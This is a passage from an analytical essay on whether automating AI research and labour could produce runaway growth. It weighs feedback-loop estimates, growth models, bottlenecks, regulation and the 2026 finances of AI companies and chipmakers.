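So the same 27 observations support both an explosion and a hard limit, depending on what counts as an experiment, and they can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

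Probably only some discoveries require experiments near full size. A programmer who makes a model run faster on the same chip can test the change in minutes, whereas a new training method may work on small models and fail on large ones. AI could also reduce the need for large experiments by getting better at predicting their results from small ones.

### Can part of the research stay human?

Research may also have to wait for people. If people still have to do half of the work, even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore requires two things for an intelligence explosion, that AI become efficient fast enough and that the share of tasks only people can do shrink fast enough. Neither can make up for the other, because when a fixed set of chips takes on more kinds of task, each task gets less computing power.

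In this model, an explosion can happen even though AI never automates the last bit of research, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. The paper estimates that each doubling of research input cuts this share to two-fifths of its former size, more than three times the rate that an explosion requires. Efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its r is only 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew each input at random from a plausible range, but the paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

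The estimate for the human share comes from benchmark tests, in which the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is much messier. He calculates that extrapolations from such tests overstate the length of task that AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI by a factor of 33, and that the gap is growing. The calculation of the human share uses only the rate of growth, so the gap matters only because it is growing. Still, by the paper's formula, the condition would fail only if the doubling time were longer than about 450 days.

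### AI doing AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from real work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on these longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. This suggests that the length of task they can manage at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months, well within the 450 days. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

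Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

These success rates measure how much of the work AI can do, so they aren't estimates of r, which is how much better the software gets in return for that work. If r were 0.7, progress would slow down even if agents completed every task they were given. The rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not the work of deciding what to try. OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgement, and they credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra. They said an AI coding tool had helped produce key insights for Astra's successor.

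Heavy use of agents can even be evidence of a lower r. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Those hours are research input, so if software improved no faster than before, each unit of research would be producing less.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a broader version of this point. He argues that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things, and that none of them amounts to an intelligence explosion. He notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. That seems likely for some time, but it would prevent an explosion only if this work stopped shrinking as a share of the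 whole.

The speed of progress is better evidence than task success. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models' score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, but this relies on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which they think is too high. They also think the gain per point is rising.

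Stronger evidence came in November 2026, when METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the figure is right, the increase could be a one-time jump, like the eightfold one in the example. Showing that B is positive would require the rate to keep rising without more chips or staff.

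### A loop that needs no new capital

Suppose a company finds an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power. It can then run twice as many AI researchers without buying anything. The algorithm is non-rival, so every chip the company owns can use it at once. If r is above one, machine intelligence could undergo runaway growth even if the stock of machines stayed fixed.

In the software loop, nobody has to sell anything or reinvest a profit between rounds, though the fixed stock of chips might hold growth back. The capital thesis doesn't predict a loop like this, because Land's circuit grows through sales and investment. Loops that pass through chip factories or the wider economy do need investment, but they are slower.

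Land could answer that software is capital too, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts it as such. But statisticians usually value software that a company writes for itself by what it cost to write, so an algorithm that an AI found in an afternoon would add almost nothing to measured capital, even if it doubled the output of every data centre. Land could still call the algorithm capital because it contributes to acceleration, but he would then be returning to the definition that no evidence could contradict.

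He has a better answer, which is that companies spent enormous sums on chips before any such loop could start. Accumulation may therefore be necessary for an intelligence explosion without being the feedback that drives it. Software progress may also have depended on hardware more than the equations allow. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that new algorithms have helped much more in the largest training runs than in small ones. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suited the growing supply of chips, and might find different ones if the supply stopped growing. But if large gains are only possible at ever larger scale, a company with a fixed set of chips would soon have better algorithms than it could use, and the loop would stall until somebody paid for more hardware.

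## What changes when machines can replace all labour?

A company whose software needs more computing power than its chips provide has to wait for people to build more chips, and spending more money can't quickly increase the number of people who do that work. If machines could do all the work in the economy, including building more machines, the supply of workers would no longer limit the feedback loop. Growth would then become much faster almost automatically. For growth to keep accelerating, the machines would also have to get better.

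### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two abilities that people often confuse. Machines can replicate themselves if they can do all the work of production, including making more machines. They can improve themselves if they can also do the research needed to make better machines.

Suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. Output is then

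Y = A·K + h·L

where A is what one machine produces in a year and h is what one worker produces. Machines multiply and people don't, so the workers' part of output shrinks towards nothing and the economy turns into the AK economy, with Y = A·K. The machines then multiply at the steady rate s·A − δ, where s is the share of output that owners reinvest and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Replication therefore removes the diminishing returns that held B at −0.67 in Solow's economy, but it can't take B any higher than zero.

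That changes if the machines improve. The table assumes that each machine produces enough in a year to make one more (A = 1), that owners reinvest 25% of output, and that 5% of machines wear out each year. In the last two columns, A rises by 5% a year.

| Year | Growth rate, A fixed | Machines, A fixed | Growth rate, A rising | Machines, A rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 7 | 36% | 16 |
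| 20 | 20% | 55 | 63% | 2,000 |
| 30 | 20% | 400 | 107% | 8 million |

Even the accelerating economy never reaches infinity. Ignoring wear, each doubling of its machines adds the same 3.5 percentage points to the growth rate, and Ord showed that this kind of rise is too slow to produce a singularity. Someone outside the feedback loop is still improving the machines at a steady pace.

A singularity requires the machines to improve technology. More machines then make technology advance faster, which in turn makes the machines multiply faster. Trammell and Korinek show that growth is hyperbolic in this case even if ideas keep getting harder to find at a constant rate. In the notation of the software loop, B is λ/(1 + λ + β). Setting λ to 1 and β to 3, which fits estimates by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy, gives a B of 0.2. Roodman's model gave 0.15 on similar figures.

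Automating research alone has a weaker effect. On the same estimates, if people still do the production, the long-run growth rate of technology would rise only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. There could be a large burst of growth before it settles at that rate. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has now. That capacity has been doubling every ten months, far faster than America has had to expand its research effort to keep growth steady.

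Very rich owners might also stop reinvesting and start spending. Trammell and Korinek find that the return on saving rises so quickly that this wouldn't prevent the acceleration unless people became far less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

### Could accumulation bring about full automation?

Full automation doesn't have to begin with a sudden breakthrough. As an economy accumulates equipment, each worker produces more and wages rise, while the price of a robot may stay the same. At some point the robot becomes the better investment. In Trammell and Korinek's model, this happens when

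capital per worker > price of a robot · α/(1 − α)

where α is the capital share and the robot can do everything one worker does. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. With a capital share of one-third, American firms would already find it profitable to buy such a robot for anything under about $850,000. Nobody sells one at any price.

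This argument supports Land's view. If a machine that can do all human work is possible at some cost, firms seeking profit will eventually build it, even if nobody intends full automation. But accumulation alone isn't enough. In Solow's model, capital per worker stops rising when invention stops, so wages might never get high enough to make the machine profitable.

The speed of replication depends mostly on what an artificial worker costs. Assuming the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the hardware for one digital worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year without any invention. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is also a serious estimate, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast.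 Neither figure includes a robot body. Falling chip prices would lower both figures, but at any given price, the tenfold uncertainty about the brain is enough to determine whether the economy could grow this fast.

### How much automation is enough?

Few people expect every job to disappear at once, so it matters whether partial automation can start the runaway. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) studies this with a model of a network of research sectors that raise one another's productivity. In the technological feedback, better chips let more AI systems do research, which improves software, chips and other technology. In the economic feedback, AI workers raise output, and the extra output pays for more research and chips. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

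A simplified version shows how the condition works. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every kind of work, and the number of AI workers then doubles. Effort in each field is multiplied by 2^f, which is an increase of about 9% if f is 13%. That extra effort produces more AI workers in four ways. The table shows how many further doublings each would produce if f were 1.

| Route back to more AI workers | Further doublings |
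|---|---|
| Better software, so each chip runs more of them | about 1 |
| Better chips for the same money | about 5 |
| More work done, so more output to spend on chips | 1 |
| Better technology elsewhere, so more output to spend on chips | about 0.5 |

The first two entries are the values of r for software and chip design. The last is Bloom's value of one-third for the whole economy, divided by a labour share of two-thirds because extra output also pays for ordinary machines. The total is 7.5, so growth accelerates if f times 7.5 is greater than 1, which happens when AI does more than about 13% of tasks.

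*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also puts the threshold at 13%. Their model gives chips even more weight, and automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. Automating 8% of tasks would already double the long-run growth rate.

Uneven automation can lower the threshold further. Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. In the simplified version, the other three routes contribute 5% of 6.5, or about 0.33, so the r for software has to exceed only 0.67 instead of 1. The central estimate of 1.07 is above this threshold, although its range extends down to 0.45. Davidson and colleagues simulated this combination with figures based on recent AI progress, and output reached a singularity within six years.

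The result depends heavily on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Enough cheap AI work can then always make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important, and that the six-year figure ignores them. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. An economy only just past the threshold might still take many decades to reach very fast growth. Real economies have bottlenecks, so the 13% is best read as the point at which B would turn positive without them.

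### Loops through chips and factories

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives separate odds that each of three feedback loops would accelerate.

| Loop | What AI does | r | Odds alone | Odds with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes better algorithms | about 1 | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
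| Chip production | Builds more chip factories, using robots | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The figure for chip technology starts at 5. Forethought lowers it to 3 because thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs to chip research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also let companies train more capable models. It then lowers the figure to 4 because the easy ideas run out. Some experts think current chip designs are close to their physical limits, which helps explain why such a high r gets odds of only 65%.

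Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because replication alone brings r to 1, the threshold for acceleration. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement raises r further. Scarcer raw materials would lower it. These estimates give the odds of *some* acceleration, however slight, not of an explosion, and they ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

The same loop could spread from chips to all of industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to start later and move more slowly than an intelligence explosion. At first, AI would direct human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better-run organisations might triple output, and people who had lost office jobs might double the number of manual workers, for a combined rise of roughly tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and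 the factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, machines too small to see would do the building.

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates a similar speed of growth from data on American industry. He uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The calculation is much like von Neumann's for corn and iron, but with real industries, and gives a doubling time of about a year. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post agi growth*, Binder says that this holds even with heavy regulation.

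Actual robots multiply far more slowly. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, annual production doubles about every three years, and a shortage of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearing, limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Present growth reflects human demand and factories run by people, so it doesn't refute Binder's estimate, but nobody has yet observed the kind of economy the estimate describes.

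### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists expect the tasks that machines can't do, which they call weak links, to hold back the rest. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

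Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of automation in 2019. Production requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. Each time machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, the same workers can do twice as much of each task that is left. Trammell and Korinek explain that growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The model can therefore explain how growth stayed fairly constant through two centuries of automation.

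Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became *infinitely* good at some of the work. If c is that work's share of all costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Thinking work that a person could do at a computer makes up perhaps a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by only 18%.

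Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula to argue for explosive growth. They get much larger numbers partly because they assume more work gets automated, and partly because they let the workers and equipment that automation frees move to the remaining tasks. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

| Share of work that machines can't do | σ | Output multiplied by, if nobody moves | Output multiplied by, if everyone can move |
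|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Two-thirds | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| One-tenth | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| One-tenth | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

The truth is probably between the last two columns, since a programmer can retrain as an electrician, but retraining takes time. Even a hundredfold gain is a one-time rise, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if it took long enough, growth might never reach the 30% a year they call explosive. They doubt it would take that long. The last tasks are the most valuable to automate, because each had been holding back everything else, so automation at a steady pace should produce slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end.

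Jones and Tonetti's own simulations show the same pattern. Feedback in their model is roughly equivalent to a B of −0.05 if machines everywhere improve at the rate they have across American private business, and to a B of 1.06 if they improve as fast as in the computer industry. In the slower case, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the faster case, growth is close to 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks are always done by people. If people always do 5% of tasks, growth in either case eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

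The historical part of this work is less solid than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate how far each of a long list of tasks had been automated in different years. Those estimates imply that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

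The blog Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti assume automation will come too late, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Recent AI progress does suggest that thinking will be automated earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. But on their formula, even perfect thinking adds little while people do the physical work, so progress in robotics matters more to this dispute than better language models.

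New kinds of work won't guarantee that some tasks stay human forever. Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that had all of them could also do any new job. Customers may still prefer a human priest, nanny or footballer. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences might apply to 5 to 10% of today's work, and that output could still grow at least a thousandfold. Their growth estimate assumes a σ of about 0.7 for what people want to consume, much more favourable to growth than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

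Machines could also multiply explosively while consumption grew much more slowly. Suppose robots make all the machines, but consumer goods still need workers, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of one and a capital share of one-third. If the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10%, and workers in consumer industries still earn two-thirds of those industries' income. Runaway growth could then occur mainly among steelworks and machine makers, as Land's circuit seems to require.

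### Smaller forecasts

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, productivity would rise by less than 1% on the first estimate and by about 7% on the second. Both estimates cover one decade of partial automation, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which machines do everything.

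One could extend Acemoglu's scepticism by arguing that AI probably won't make growth accelerate, because electricity, cars and computers didn't. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a starting point for almost any new technology, such as fusion power. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because labour is the one major input that an economy can't increase by spending money. This is a good reason to treat full automation differently, but not AI that only helps people work faster.

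### Land, energy and regulation

Machines need space, metals and power, and the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5%. If that share stayed at 5% and machines did all the work, each 1% of yearly technological progress would support growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy where capital earns one-third of income. Growth would be exponential if technology improved at a constant rate, but it would accelerate, despite the fixed supply of land, if machines did the research too.

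Erdil and Besiroglu express the same point as a threshold. If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom's figures imply, growth accelerates when doubling everything that money can buy raises output by at least 60%. With a resource share of 5%, that doubling would raise output by 93%.

The share might not stay at 5%, because resources could become the new bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas occupy only 1.5% of habitable land. If output could grow a hundredfold before reaching physical limits, growth could continue for about 17 years at 30% a year, or for less than seven years if output doubled every year. These limits therefore wouldn't stop an explosion from starting, but they could end it within a generation unless technology produced more from each acre and kilowatt-hour.

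Governments might stop it sooner by restricting the training of large models or by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts, which would create weak links by law. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to work for several decades. They expect controls on AI to resemble leaky nuclear arms control more than the tight regulation of nuclear power, because AI could bring both wealth and military advantage. They cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Parliament gave up.

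The example is weaker than it sounds because Britain was trying to keep a technology from foreigners, not to slow its use at home. In 2026, as Binder notes, the American government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The controls were temporary, which fits Erdil and Besiroglu's view, but they also show that a government can act quickly when it wants to.

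Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to explosive growth and judge it about as likely as not this century if AI becomes able to do nearly all work. They warn against multiplying the objections' probabilities as if they were independent, because if intelligence turns out to be very good at getting around one bottleneck, it will probably be good at getting around others.

### Automating research or automating everything else

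Davidson and colleagues treat research as the main driver of the explosion, but Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues the opposite. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes only 0.4 points of this to private and public research together, and about half to investment in capital. A 10% increase in labour raises output by about 6%, about five times the effect of a 10% increase in research. So a company with a machine that can do any job would earn most of its money from work other than research.

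Epoch AI also doubts that AI will automate science first. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist. The rest require things like handling tissue samples or running a study over months, and an AI that can do all that can probably do most other jobs.

These arguments are convincing for medicine but much less so for research on AI itself, which is done almost entirely on computers. OpenAI's agents already do some of that work unaided, while humanoid robots are still rare. Epoch AI's growth figures also come from an economy in which research has never produced more researchers. The figures are a good guide to where AI will earn money, but a poor one to which loop has the largest r.

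If Epoch AI is right, the explosion would look more like the one accelerationists describe, with firms everywhere buying machines because they are cheaper than workers. It would also be easy to notice, because Epoch AI expects waves of job losses well before growth takes off.

### Who would own the machines?

In the AK economy, profit becomes nearly all of income, whereas Marx expected it to disappear as machines replaced workers. If workers produce half of output today and the number of machines doubles every year, the workers' share falls to 0.1% after ten years, even if nobody's pay is cut.

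Wages could rise or fall. If machines are slightly worse than people at some tasks, skill at those tasks becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, and pay can rise quickly. But pay can also fall if firms turn the equipment that made workers productive into robots, leaving each worker with less to work with. Scarce land makes this worse, and Trammell and Korinek find that wages can fall towards zero if machines can do everything people do and both need land. They conclude that we can't yet tell from theory which of these will happen.

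The distribution of wealth is easier to predict. The French economist Thomas Piketty warned in 2014 that capital would become more and more concentrated. His argument assumed that capital easily replaces labour, but most evidence indicates that it hasn't so far. Trammell and Korinek think AI could still prove him right about this century, because people would no longer have wages to make up for a lack of wealth.

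High returns also magnify the effect of differences in thrift. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 80% of its returns while the other reinvests 40%. At a return of 5% a year, compounded continuously, the thriftier family is 1.8 times as rich as the other after 30 years. At 30% a year, it is about 37 times as rich.

People who live on capital already save more than people who live on wages, so moving income from workers to owners would probably raise s and speed up growth. Taxing the owners and giving the money to people who spend it would slow growth. Neither would change B. Growth in an economy without workers would still depend on how much its owners reinvested, and it would stop if they consumed everything the economy made.

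## Does investment in AI already pay for its own growth?

AI companies already run a loop of this kind, although it still depends on many people. They buy chips, sell the services the chips provide, and spend the revenue on more chips. The loop is closed if the services earn enough, after wages, electricity and other running costs, to pay for the next round of chips. Otherwise it is open, and lenders, shareholders or another line of business must make up the difference. A search company that relies on advertising income to buy AI chips still has an open AI loop, even though it doesn't need a loan.

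Investment can pay for its own growth at one rate and still need outside money to grow faster. Suppose a company owns $100 million of chips, which earn $40 million a year after running costs, and a fifth of them wear out each year. It can spend $20 million replacing those and $20 million on additional chips, so it can grow by up to 20% a year on its own earnings, which is Marx's limit on growth financed from profit. To grow by 70%, it would need $20 million for replacements and $70 million for additional chips, and outsiders would have to supply $50 million of that.

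### From the customer to the chipmaker

Customers pay a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer rents computing power from a cloud company such as Amazon, which buys many of its chips from Nvidia. The table covers July to September 2026, except for Nvidia, whose quarter ended on 25 October. OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) and Anthropic's from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Nvidia's come from *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) and Amazon's from the company itself (Amazon, 2026).

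| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | −13.5 |
| Anthropic | 17 | −0.6 |
| Amazon Web Services | 46 | 17.8 |
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 65.3 (after tax) |

Anthropic is close to breaking even, and would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. It also appears to pass the test for a closed loop easily, because it mostly rents its computing power and the chips appear in the accounts of the companies it rents from. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. Over the same six months, computing and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion out of $16.3 billion in revenue, as reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*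 (EconoTimes, 2026).

In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, which was $42.4 billion less than it spent on property and equipment. It therefore earned about 80 cents for every dollar it invested, down from $1.13 a year earlier, and even the 80 cents includes income from shopping and advertising. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was $75.9 billion, mostly for its cloud business and AI, according to the Chinese journalist 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. The cloud business made an operating profit of less than a quarter of that amount.

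The shortfall looks smaller if we treat the cloud companies and Nvidia as a single business. Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, so much of what Amazon overspends on chips stays in the industry. Nvidia could reinvest all of that profit, but it returned $28.1 billion, or 43% of it, to shareholders that quarter.

OpenAI is the furthest from paying for its own growth. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts its 2026 cash shortfall about 80% above its earlier forecast. With revenue of about $35 billion, a $45 billion shortfall means OpenAI would spend roughly $2.30 for every dollar of revenue. In 2027 it expects revenue of $105 billion and a shortfall of $40 billion, which would lower spending to $1.38 per dollar of revenue. To meet that forecast, sales would have to start growing again soon. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized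 Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months by the end of November.

### Who supplies the rest

Epoch AI compared capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations. Since 2023 the spending has grown by about 70% a year and the cash by about 23%. Extending those trends, Epoch AI found that total spending would overtake total cash around the third quarter of 2026, with Alphabet crossing early in 2027 and Meta later that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Alphabet and Meta crossed sooner, in the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon and SpaceX also spent more than their operations earned but Microsoft did not.

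This doesn't make the cloud companies unprofitable, because accountants spread a chip's cost over the years it is in use, but somebody has to provide the cash now. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed on the stock market in November.

Some of the money comes from suppliers. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and may invest up to $5 billion more. It also offers a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Another newsletter, Augment Pulse, describes a planned $36 billion debt deal to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom would guarantee the lenders part of the chips' later value. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers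 and customers total $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Deals like these can make AI investment appear to pay for its own growth when it doesn't. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though no user has paid for anything. If the customer then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer. The distortion is probably modest by now in Amazon's case, because the $8 billion it invested over three years is less than half of what Anthropic's customers paid in a single quarter.

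### Is the build-out accelerating?

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that capital spending by the same five companies that Epoch AI studied has been growing faster each year. It rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and forecasts made early in 2026 had it rising 98% that year, to $755 billion. These figures are consistent with a positive B, but they don't show that the loop itself is accelerating, because a company can also raise its spending faster every year by drawing on more outside money.

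Computing power is a better quantity to track, and its growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, largely because of newer chips. In November, Epoch AI published an estimate of 4.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026, and it expects that pace to slow as well.

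The evidence from revenue is mixed. Growth at Amazon's cloud business has risen for six quarters in a row and reached 39% a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, describes a flywheel in which customers move their data to Amazon's cloud, run AI on it there, and so use more storage and computing, which pays for further investment. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which is still very fast, but the growth rate fell as the company got bigger.

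Investors don't forecast runaway growth. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending levelling off at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. These forecasts deserve little trust, though, because between January and July 2026 analysts raised their forecast of that year's AI capital spending from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

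### Cheaper answers, smaller earnings

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. This makes chips far more useful, but not necessarily more profitable.

Suppose a company's chips perform 100 tasks a year at $1 each, and running them costs $40, which leaves $60 for new chips. Better software then lets the same chips do 1,300 tasks, and competition cuts the price to a thirteenth of a dollar. If customers buy all 1,300, revenue stays at $100 and the company still has $60 for new chips. If they buy only 800, the chips do eight times as much work as before, but revenue falls to about $62 and the money left for new chips falls by almost two-thirds, to $22. Earnings would rise only if customers bought more than 13 times as many tasks as before.

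Developers have avoided most of this so far by selling a better product each year instead of the same one at a lower price. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, only about 5% of its second-quarter revenue. Owners of older chips are more exposed, and The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

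Marx expected accumulation to slow when measured in value but speed up when measured in useful things. Cheap AI could have the same effect, and this doesn't require his theory of value to be true. The software loop would remain intact because it doesn't depend on sales.

### Memory, power and voters

Rising costs also put pressure on the loop. AI chips need large amounts of memory, which only three companies now supply worldwide. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (NewKerala, 2026) summarises a report by the investment bank Jefferies on the pricing power that scarcity gives these suppliers. When memory prices rise, the same budget buys less computing power. Lang and Uberti (2026) report in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* that high memory prices have also hurt sales of personal computers, and that Intel's shares fell 29% in one day after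 the company forecast a long slump.

Data centres also need land, permits and electricity. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Spending more doesn't always speed up construction. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

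These worries contributed to a fall in technology shares that autumn. On 5 November an index of chip shares fell by as much as 11.2%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists the reasons investors gave. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that opposition to data centres would delay construction. UBS analysts thought pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which hurt smaller cloud companies that depend on borrowing. The cost of insuring the debt of one such company, CoreWeave, reached a record. Investors also doubted that the spending would earn an adequate return.

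A fall in share prices is poor evidence about what AI will eventually earn, but it matters a good deal to a feedback loop that needs outside money. A company whose shares have halved in price must sell twice as many to raise the same sum. High share prices had made investment cheaper to fund, and that investment had raised chipmakers' profits and therefore their share prices. This feedback can run in reverse even if the chips work as well as before.

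AI can also reduce the income that pays for it. Lang and Uberti report that growth in Google's search advertising slowed partly because people were using its AI mode.

### What the spending reveals about expected gains

If current earnings don't justify the investment, the companies must expect much higher earnings later. Wachter and Wachter try to work out how much higher. They describe the AI sector with an equation much like Solow's:

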